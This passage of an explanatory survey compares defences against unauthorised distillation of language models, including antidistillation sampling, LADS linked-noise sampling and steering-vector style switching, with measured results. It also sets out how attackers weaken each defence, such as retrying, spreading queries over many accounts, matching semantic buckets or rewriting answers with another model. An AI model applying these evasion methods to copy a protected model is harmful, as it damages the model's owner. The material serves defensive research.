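Δ(v) ≈ [log p(v; θ + εg) − log p(v; θ)] / ε,

where θ stands for the proxy's parameters. The service then multiplies the teacher's probability for each token by exp(λΔ(v)) and rescales the results to sum to 1. The number λ sets the strength of the defence, and λ = 0 gives ordinary sampling.

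Suppose the teacher gives three possible next tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and λΔ is −0.5, 0.5 and 0. The altered probabilities are about 0.38, 0.52 and 0.10. The second token is now the most likely, but the service still draws the first token 38% of the time.

The target direction in which the most harmful token pushes the student appears to be the same for every prompt, even though the token itself changes. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the method as using "a single, universal proxy student". In *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues computed the proxy's gradients in advance on separate prompts and used them while generating the protected answers.

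Antidistillation sampling is therefore a coordinated defence in the same sense as gradient redirection, and pooling answers to many prompts should not cancel its effect. However, the service samples new tokens each time it answers a prompt, so some answers to the same prompt will be less damaged than others. An attacker who requests several answers can choose among them.

### What retries recover

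In *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues tested how much this choice helps, using 5,231 prompts from GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems. The teacher was a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters, and the student had 3 billion. They focused on five strengths of antidistillation sampling at which the teacher still solved at least 70% of the problems.

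Savani and colleagues tested an attacker who asks for one answer per prompt and trains a student model on every answer received. Against this attacker, the defence reduces the student's accuracy by about 40% when it reduces the teacher's by 20%. At the stronger settings, the student is worse after training on the teacher's answers than it was before.

Libon and colleagues also let the attacker clean up obvious defects in the collected text on its own computer and retry prompts that had produced wrong answers. Cleaning alone made the answers worth training on at all five strengths. Retrying added little, because the attacker had only 5,231 queries in total and each retry used one that could have gone to another prompt.

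More queries made a much larger difference. At the three weakest settings, the student recovered almost all of its lost accuracy once the attacker could send about 10,500 queries, twice the number of prompts it had. With enough queries, an attacker with slightly more control over the API came close to full recovery at all five settings.

These results suggest that a shared direction survives less well in text than in a classifier's probabilities. Choosing correct answers may not remove the whole effect, because a correct answer may still contain tokens that push the student the wrong way. But at the weaker settings, the remaining effect did little damage.

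A fair limit on the attacker's queries is hard to set. Libon and colleagues propose a matched-utility budget. If the defence makes answers less reliable, an honest user has to ask more often to get a correct one, and the test should allow the attacker the same number of retries. The budget is the number of prompts multiplied by the average number of attempts an honest user would need per prompt.

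If every attempt had a 70% chance of success, an honest user would need an average of 1/0.7, or about 1.4, attempts per prompt. Real problems differ in difficulty, which raises that average. If half the problems had a success rate of 95% and the other half 45%, the average success rate would still be 70%, but the user would need about 1.6 attempts per prompt, or about 8,600 queries for 5,231 prompts.

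With this budget, the student recovered nearly all its accuracy at the stronger settings too. This result is an interpolation between the query budgets Libon and colleagues tested. They calculated the number of attempts only from problems that the teacher solved within 16 tries, which were more than 90% of the total. Including the rest would have made the budget larger.

The argument depends on honest users noticing wrong answers and trying again. A pupil who copies a wrong solution does not retry. If most customers were like that, the matched-utility budget would give the attacker too much, but the defence would also hurt those customers more, because they would be left with wrong answers.

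### How much other altered text protects

In *DistillGuard*, Jiang (2026) measured how much protection simpler ways of altering text provide. His measure, distillation effectiveness, is the student's test score after training on defended answers divided by its score after training on undefended ones. A value of 1 means no protection, and lower values mean more protection. Distillation cost is the fraction of the teacher's own score that the defence removes.

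The teacher had 14 billion parameters and the student 7 billion, and both came from the Qwen family. The student trained on answers to 10,000 prompts covering maths, programming and general instructions. Jiang tried nine defence settings: three strengths of paraphrasing, three rates of deliberately wrong answers, two length limits, and removing the reasoning steps so that only the final answer remained. The table shows four of them:

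| Defence | Effectiveness of distillation, maths | Effectiveness, programming | Effectiveness, conversation | Average cost to users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest paraphrasing | 1.024 | 0.986 | 1.026 | 0.070 |
| 30% wrong answers | 0.982 | 1.026 | 0.930 | 0.098 |
| Limit of 512 tokens | 0.950 | 1.020 | 0.988 | 0.046 |
| Reasoning removed | 0.463 | 1.026 | 0.944 | 0.311 |

Of the 27 combinations of defence and test, 26 had an effectiveness between 0.930 and 1.026. The exception was removing the reasoning, which cut the student's maths score from 67.8% to 31.4%. But it also cut the teacher's score from 78.4% to 12.6%, so a service that did this would be nearly useless for maths.

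The results for wrong answers resemble those for independent label flips. When the service answered 30% of prompts wrongly, the maths score honest users got from the teacher fell by 23.5%, but the student's score fell by only 1.8%. The service chose the prompts at random and asked the teacher for a plausible wrong solution to each, so the errors probably had little in common. Jiang did not test a coordinated version, in which every wrong answer would teach the same false method.

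The effectiveness measure can also make defences look weaker than they are, because it compares total scores rather than the gains from distillation. Suppose a student scores 60% before training, 68% after training on undefended answers and 60% after training on defended ones. The defence has removed all the benefit of the theft, yet the effectiveness is 0.88. This matters here because Jiang's student was already a capable model. He also tested only one pair of models and the simplest attacker, and he left antidistillation sampling for later work.

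Liu and colleagues did include it in their benchmark, which compares defences across several attacks. The victim was a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters, the student had 7 billion, and each attack used 1,000 queries. Among the attacks, SeqKD trains the student directly on the victim's answers to a fixed set of prompts. QEDKS generates new prompts and follow-up questions. SODA trains the student to prefer the victim's answers to its own.

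Besides antidistillation sampling, the table includes DOGe, which changes the teacher by further training so that students learn less from its text, and Trace Rewriting, in which a language model rewrites each answer before the customer sees it. The figures are the student's average accuracy on six tests:

| Attack | No defence | Antidistillation sampling | DOGe | Trace Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
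| SeqKD | 57.6% | 56.8% | 56.6% | 57.3% |
| QEDKS | 63.3% | 59.8% | 63.8% | 62.6% |
| SODA | 57.7% | 58.3% | 57.5% | 57.1% |

Antidistillation sampling lowered QEDKS's result by 3.5 points, and no other entry differs from the undefended result by more than about one point. SODA did slightly better with antidistillation sampling than without it. Differences this small could be due to chance.

Students may also gain too little from the stolen answers on this benchmark for the defences to have much effect. In a separate test with Llama models, a student trained with SeqKD reached 60.7% accuracy with 100 queries, 61.1% with 1,000 and 60.5% with 10,000. If a hundred times as many answers make no difference to a student's accuracy, altering the answers is unlikely to make much difference either.

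A defence can look far stronger in other conditions. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) report in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* that their rewritten answers reduced a student's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test, to about 10%, close to guessing. In the benchmark by Liu and colleagues, Trace Rewriting never lowered a student's score by more than 0.8 points. The models and tests differ, so neither result refutes the other, but an owner could not predict from either how well the method would protect a different model.

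### Linking the random draws behind different accounts

*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) presents LADS, a method that keeps the teacher's probabilities and changes only the random numbers used to sample from them. Each account's answers still follow the teacher's usual distribution, but the answers to different accounts depend on each other.

A generated answer is a fixed function G(q, ε) of the prompt *q* and random noise ε. For text, the noise can be a list of random numbers between 0 and 1, one for each token. If the teacher gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 and "no" 0.3, a number below 0.7 produces "yes" and a higher one produces "no". Two requests with the same prompt and the same random numbers get identical answers. Computers generate these numbers from a starting value called a seed, so a service can link two answers by giving them the same seed.

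LADS sorts prompts into buckets by meaning and keeps a counter for each account and bucket. For each request, it does the following:

1. Find the bucket *i* that the prompt belongs to.
2. Add one to this account's counter for bucket *i*. Call the new count *a*.
3. Compute a seed from the pair (*i*, *a*), using a secret key.
4. Generate the answer as usual, with the noise that this seed produces.

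If two accounts each send the same prompt three times, both receive the same three answers in the same order. An attacker who controls both accounts therefore gets only three different answers from six queries.

An honest user with one account can't detect the defence. The seed changes only the noise, not the function *G*, and the noise for any one request looks like an ordinary random draw to someone without the key. Each answer therefore has the same distribution as it would without the defence. The counter rises with every request, so an account never gets the same seed twice, and its answers remain independent of each other. A defence that alters probabilities cannot guarantee either property.

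LADS is also a stateful defence, but it keeps a simpler record than QUEEN or D-ADD. It stores counts instead of past queries, and it does not identify attackers.

The guarantee holds for each account separately, but not for all customers together. Suppose the teacher answers a certain medical question wrongly 20% of the time. Without LADS, about 20% of the customers who ask it get a wrong answer. With fully linked noise, everyone who sends that exact prompt as their first request in its bucket gets the same answer. Each customer's risk is still 20%, but there is now a 20% chance that the owner misinforms all of them at once.

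### What the theorems say about many accounts

Suppose an attacker has *K* accounts and sends *T* queries from each. In the simplest case there are no prompts, and every query returns a sample from the same distribution. Ordinary sampling gives the attacker *KT* independent samples, whereas LADS gives every account the same *T* samples.

Diao and colleagues use this to bound the generalisation gap, the difference between a student's average loss on the collected samples and its average loss on new ones. A large gap means the student has learned accidents of its training data. For *n* independent samples, the gap is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

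2Rₙ + B √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

Here *B* is the largest possible loss, and Rₙ, the Rademacher complexity, measures how well students of this type can fit pure noise in *n* samples. For many types of model, Rₙ shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Ordinary sampling gives *n* = *KT*, and LADS gives *n* = *T*, so linking the accounts makes the bound √*K* times larger, or about seven times larger with 50 accounts. Each account would have to send 50 times as many queries to restore the original bound, which would make the accounts much easier to notice.

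As with QUEEN's formula, a looser bound proves little by itself. But in this simplest case the conclusion holds without the bound, because 50 copies of a sample contain no more information than one.

Prompts make the result weaker. If the attacker's task covers *N* buckets, the theorem has *NT* in place of *KT*, plus one term that grows with the differences between prompts in the same bucket and another for chance variation in how often each bucket comes up. The theorem therefore guarantees protection only when the attacker has far more accounts than its task has buckets. A task like "school maths" could easily cover thousands of buckets.

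The method may still work outside that range, because *NT* is a pessimistic count that allows for an account sending all *T* queries to a single bucket. If every account spreads its queries evenly, it reaches a count of only *T*/*N* in each bucket, so there are about *N* × *T*/*N* = *T* different seeds in total, regardless of the number of accounts.

### Partly linked noise

Identical answers are an extreme form of linking. For models that start from normally distributed noise, as many image generators do, Diao and colleagues also mix shared noise with fresh noise:

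ε = √α × (shared noise) + √(1−α) × (fresh noise).

The mixture has the same distribution as ordinary noise, because its variance is α + (1 − α) = 1. The noise for two accounts with the same seed has a correlation of α.

The earlier variance formula illustrates how correlation limits the benefit of pooling. If 50 accounts each return a number and the numbers have a correlation of 0.5, their average has (1 + 49 × 0.5)/50 = 51% of the variance of a single answer, compared with 2% if the answers were independent. Pooling the attacker's 50 accounts then reduces the variance about as much as averaging two independent answers.

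That calculation applies to averages of numbers. Training an image generator is different, because partly linked noise still produces 50 different pictures, and the student can learn something from each.

### The image and text experiments

For the image test, Diao and colleagues used EDM2, a family of models that generate pictures of a requested ImageNet class. The teacher had either 777 million or 125 million parameters, and the student had 31 million. The attacker collected a million images through 50 accounts, 20,000 from each. The researchers randomly divided ImageNet's 1,000 classes into about 250 buckets of four. To imitate sorting errors, they sent each query to its correct bucket with probability β and to a random one otherwise.

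They measured the student with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the features of two sets of images using the same formula that Mei and colleagues use to compare an account with the training data. Lower is better. The table gives the student's distance from real images and from the teacher's images:

| α and β | Large teacher: distance from real images | Large teacher: distance from teacher's images | Small teacher: distance from real images | Small teacher: distance from teacher's images |
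|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no defence) | 8.50 | 4.53 | 9.39 | 2.80 |
| 0.7 | 9.20 | 5.20 | 9.75 | 3.13 |
| 0.9 | 21.09 | 16.32 | 22.67 | 13.61 |
| 1.0 | 29.8 | 26.95 | 25.94 | 29.76 |

Fully linked noise severely degrades the student. If the accounts spread their queries evenly, about 20,000 different seeds each serve four classes, so the million images include only about 80,000 distinct ones. With the large teacher, the student's loss was 0.130 on its training images and 0.848 on new ones, which suggests that it had largely memorised the training images. Without the defence, the two losses were 0.301 and 0.340. An honest user's images had a distance of 2.06 from real ones.

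At 0.7, the defence did very little, raising the student's distance from real images only from 8.50 to 9.20. The chance that two similar queries both reach the proper bucket is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so the average correlation between their noise is roughly 0.34. Averaging 50 numbers would still leave about 36% of the variance instead of 2%. The researchers changed α and β together, so the results don't show whether the protection at 0.9 came mainly from stronger linking or from more accurate sorting.

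The theorem does not cover this test, because there were about 250 buckets and only 50 accounts. The strong effect at 0.9 and above therefore supports the more optimistic count of seeds. A comparison with a student trained on one account's 20,000 independent images would show how much the other 49 accounts still contribute under LADS.

The text experiments covered maths and programming. The teacher was a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters. It rephrased each prompt nine times, and the attacker collected answers to all ten versions. Under LADS, prompts in the same bucket had the same seed with probability 0.7. In the next table, the last column is the share of the student's gain from distillation that the defence removed:

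| Test | Student | Before distillation | Ordinary sampling | LADS | Gain removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B | 43.6% | 73.4% | 62.7% | 36% |
| GSM8K | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 23.7% | 73.2% | 60.1% | 26% |
| MATH | Llama-3.1-8B | 13.5% | 28.2% | 22.5% | 39% |
| MATH | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 6.2% | 32.7% | 27.6% | 19% |
| HumanEval | Qwen2.5-7B | 56.7% | 72.0% | 65.2% | 44% |

(The paper's text gives smaller gains under LADS for GSM8K than its table does. The table's gains match the accuracies, so the last column here uses those.)

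The defence removed between a fifth and nearly half of the thief's gain without lowering the quality of any single account's answers. But every student model still ended up well above its starting point.

The size of the effect on text is somewhat surprising. The theorem assumes that similar prompts with the same noise produce similar answers, but with text, a small change in wording can change one early token, and everything after it may then differ. Linking should therefore be weaker for rephrased prompts than for identical ones. The experiments suggest that enough linking remains to matter, at least for short problems with fairly standard solutions.

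### Where linking accounts stops helping

LADS reduces the value of asking similar questions from many accounts, but an attacker whose accounts ask about different things loses much less. In the extreme case, each bucket receives queries from only one account, and no two requests share a seed. Fifty accounts with 20,000 queries each would then collect a million independently sampled answers, as they would with no defence.

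Diao and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might work out the buckets and arrange its queries to match them. They consider this difficult but possible, and note that this possibility rules out a formal guarantee of security. The attacker may not need to know the exact buckets, since any sensible sorting by meaning will separate algebra from French grammar. However, a monitor might more easily recognise accounts that specialise so narrowly.

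LADS also has no effect when the service does not sample, because there is no randomness to link across accounts. In the experiments by Jiang and by Liu and colleagues, the teacher always chose its most likely next token, so LADS would not have changed any of its answers. Jiang's results show that students can still learn a good deal from such answers.

LADS does not protect against a single heavy account, because it guarantees that each account's answers are independent of one another. The largest attack by Libon and colleagues used four queries per prompt, or about 21,000 in all. If one account sent them all, every retry would return a new independent sample. An owner therefore has to combine LADS with query limits on each account. Those limits can be lower than the total an attacker needs, because the attacker can no longer make up the shortfall by adding similar accounts.

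Some honest organisations use many accounts too. Suppose 50 employees each ask the model the same question to find out how often it makes a mistake. With fully linked noise, they would all get the same answer and might conclude that the model is always right or always wrong. A team looking for ideas would have a similar problem, because everyone would get the same suggestions.

Diao and colleagues recommend giving such customers approved access without linking. The owner would then have to check who qualifies, since an attacker would also want to be exempt. These checks bring back some of the work of identifying honest groups, which LADS otherwise avoids.

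### Switching styles between requests

*Antidistillation is Cheap* (Ngo and Chattopadhyay, 2026) uses a secret key to make the answers to one suspected attacker vary from request to request, so that the attacker cannot learn to recognise a single pattern and filter it out. LADS, by contrast, uses its key to make answers to different accounts more alike.

When a separate detector flags a user, the service writes each answer to that user in one of four styles. The answer may work through the problem in informal notes, begin with an irrelevant digression, try a wrong method before correcting it, or use dense technical jargon. The service chooses the style using a keyed hash of details such as the user's name and the time of the request. Honest users get normal answers unless the detector flags them by mistake.

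To produce a style, the defender collects 200 pairs of ordinary and styled answers and calculates the average difference between the model's internal activations for each. This difference is a steering vector. While the model writes, the service adds a scaled copy of the vector to its activations:

x̃ = x + α‖x‖v̂,

where *x* is the list of activations at one layer, ‖x‖ is its length, v̂ is the steering vector scaled to length 1, and α now stands for the strength of the style. Computing the vectors for all four styles took less than five minutes.

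The alterations do not average to zero, even though the style is chosen at random, because all four styles shift the text away from the teacher's normal way of reasoning. A student trained on the mixture therefore never sees the unaltered reasoning. On the maths tests, the mixture reduced the accuracy of most students by about 6% to 12%.

On GSM8K, using only digressions cut the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter student by up to 32%, while the mixture of styles cut it by around 10%. This fits the idea that a consistent alteration harms a student more than a varied one, but the evidence is weak because the styles also differ in how harmful they are. On the harder MATH problems, false starts generally did the most damage, so a defender who used only one style would have to guess what the attacker wanted to copy.

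Ngo and Chattopadhyay also compared their style switching method with antidistillation sampling, using the same teacher and discarding broken answers before training. The two methods protected the teacher about equally well on GSM8K. Antidistillation sampling took 719 seconds to answer 20 problems, compared with 236 for style switching and 200 for no defence. 19% of its answers also lacked a final result, compared with 1% for style switching.

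Style switching depends heavily on how many of the attacker's queries the detector catches. When the service altered half of the attacker's answers or fewer, the student models did about as well as with no defence, and the damage became clear only at 75%. An attacker with many accounts could therefore escape most of the effect if the owner identified only half of them, and the monitoring studies described earlier suggest that such accounts are hard to find.

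The defence also fails against an attacker who can afford to have a capable language model rewrite the answers in a plain style. An older paraphrasing program did not help the student models, but a 14-billion-parameter model made the answers easy to learn from again. The digressions, false starts and jargon had made the answers longer, which gave the rewriting model more detail than the informal notes did.
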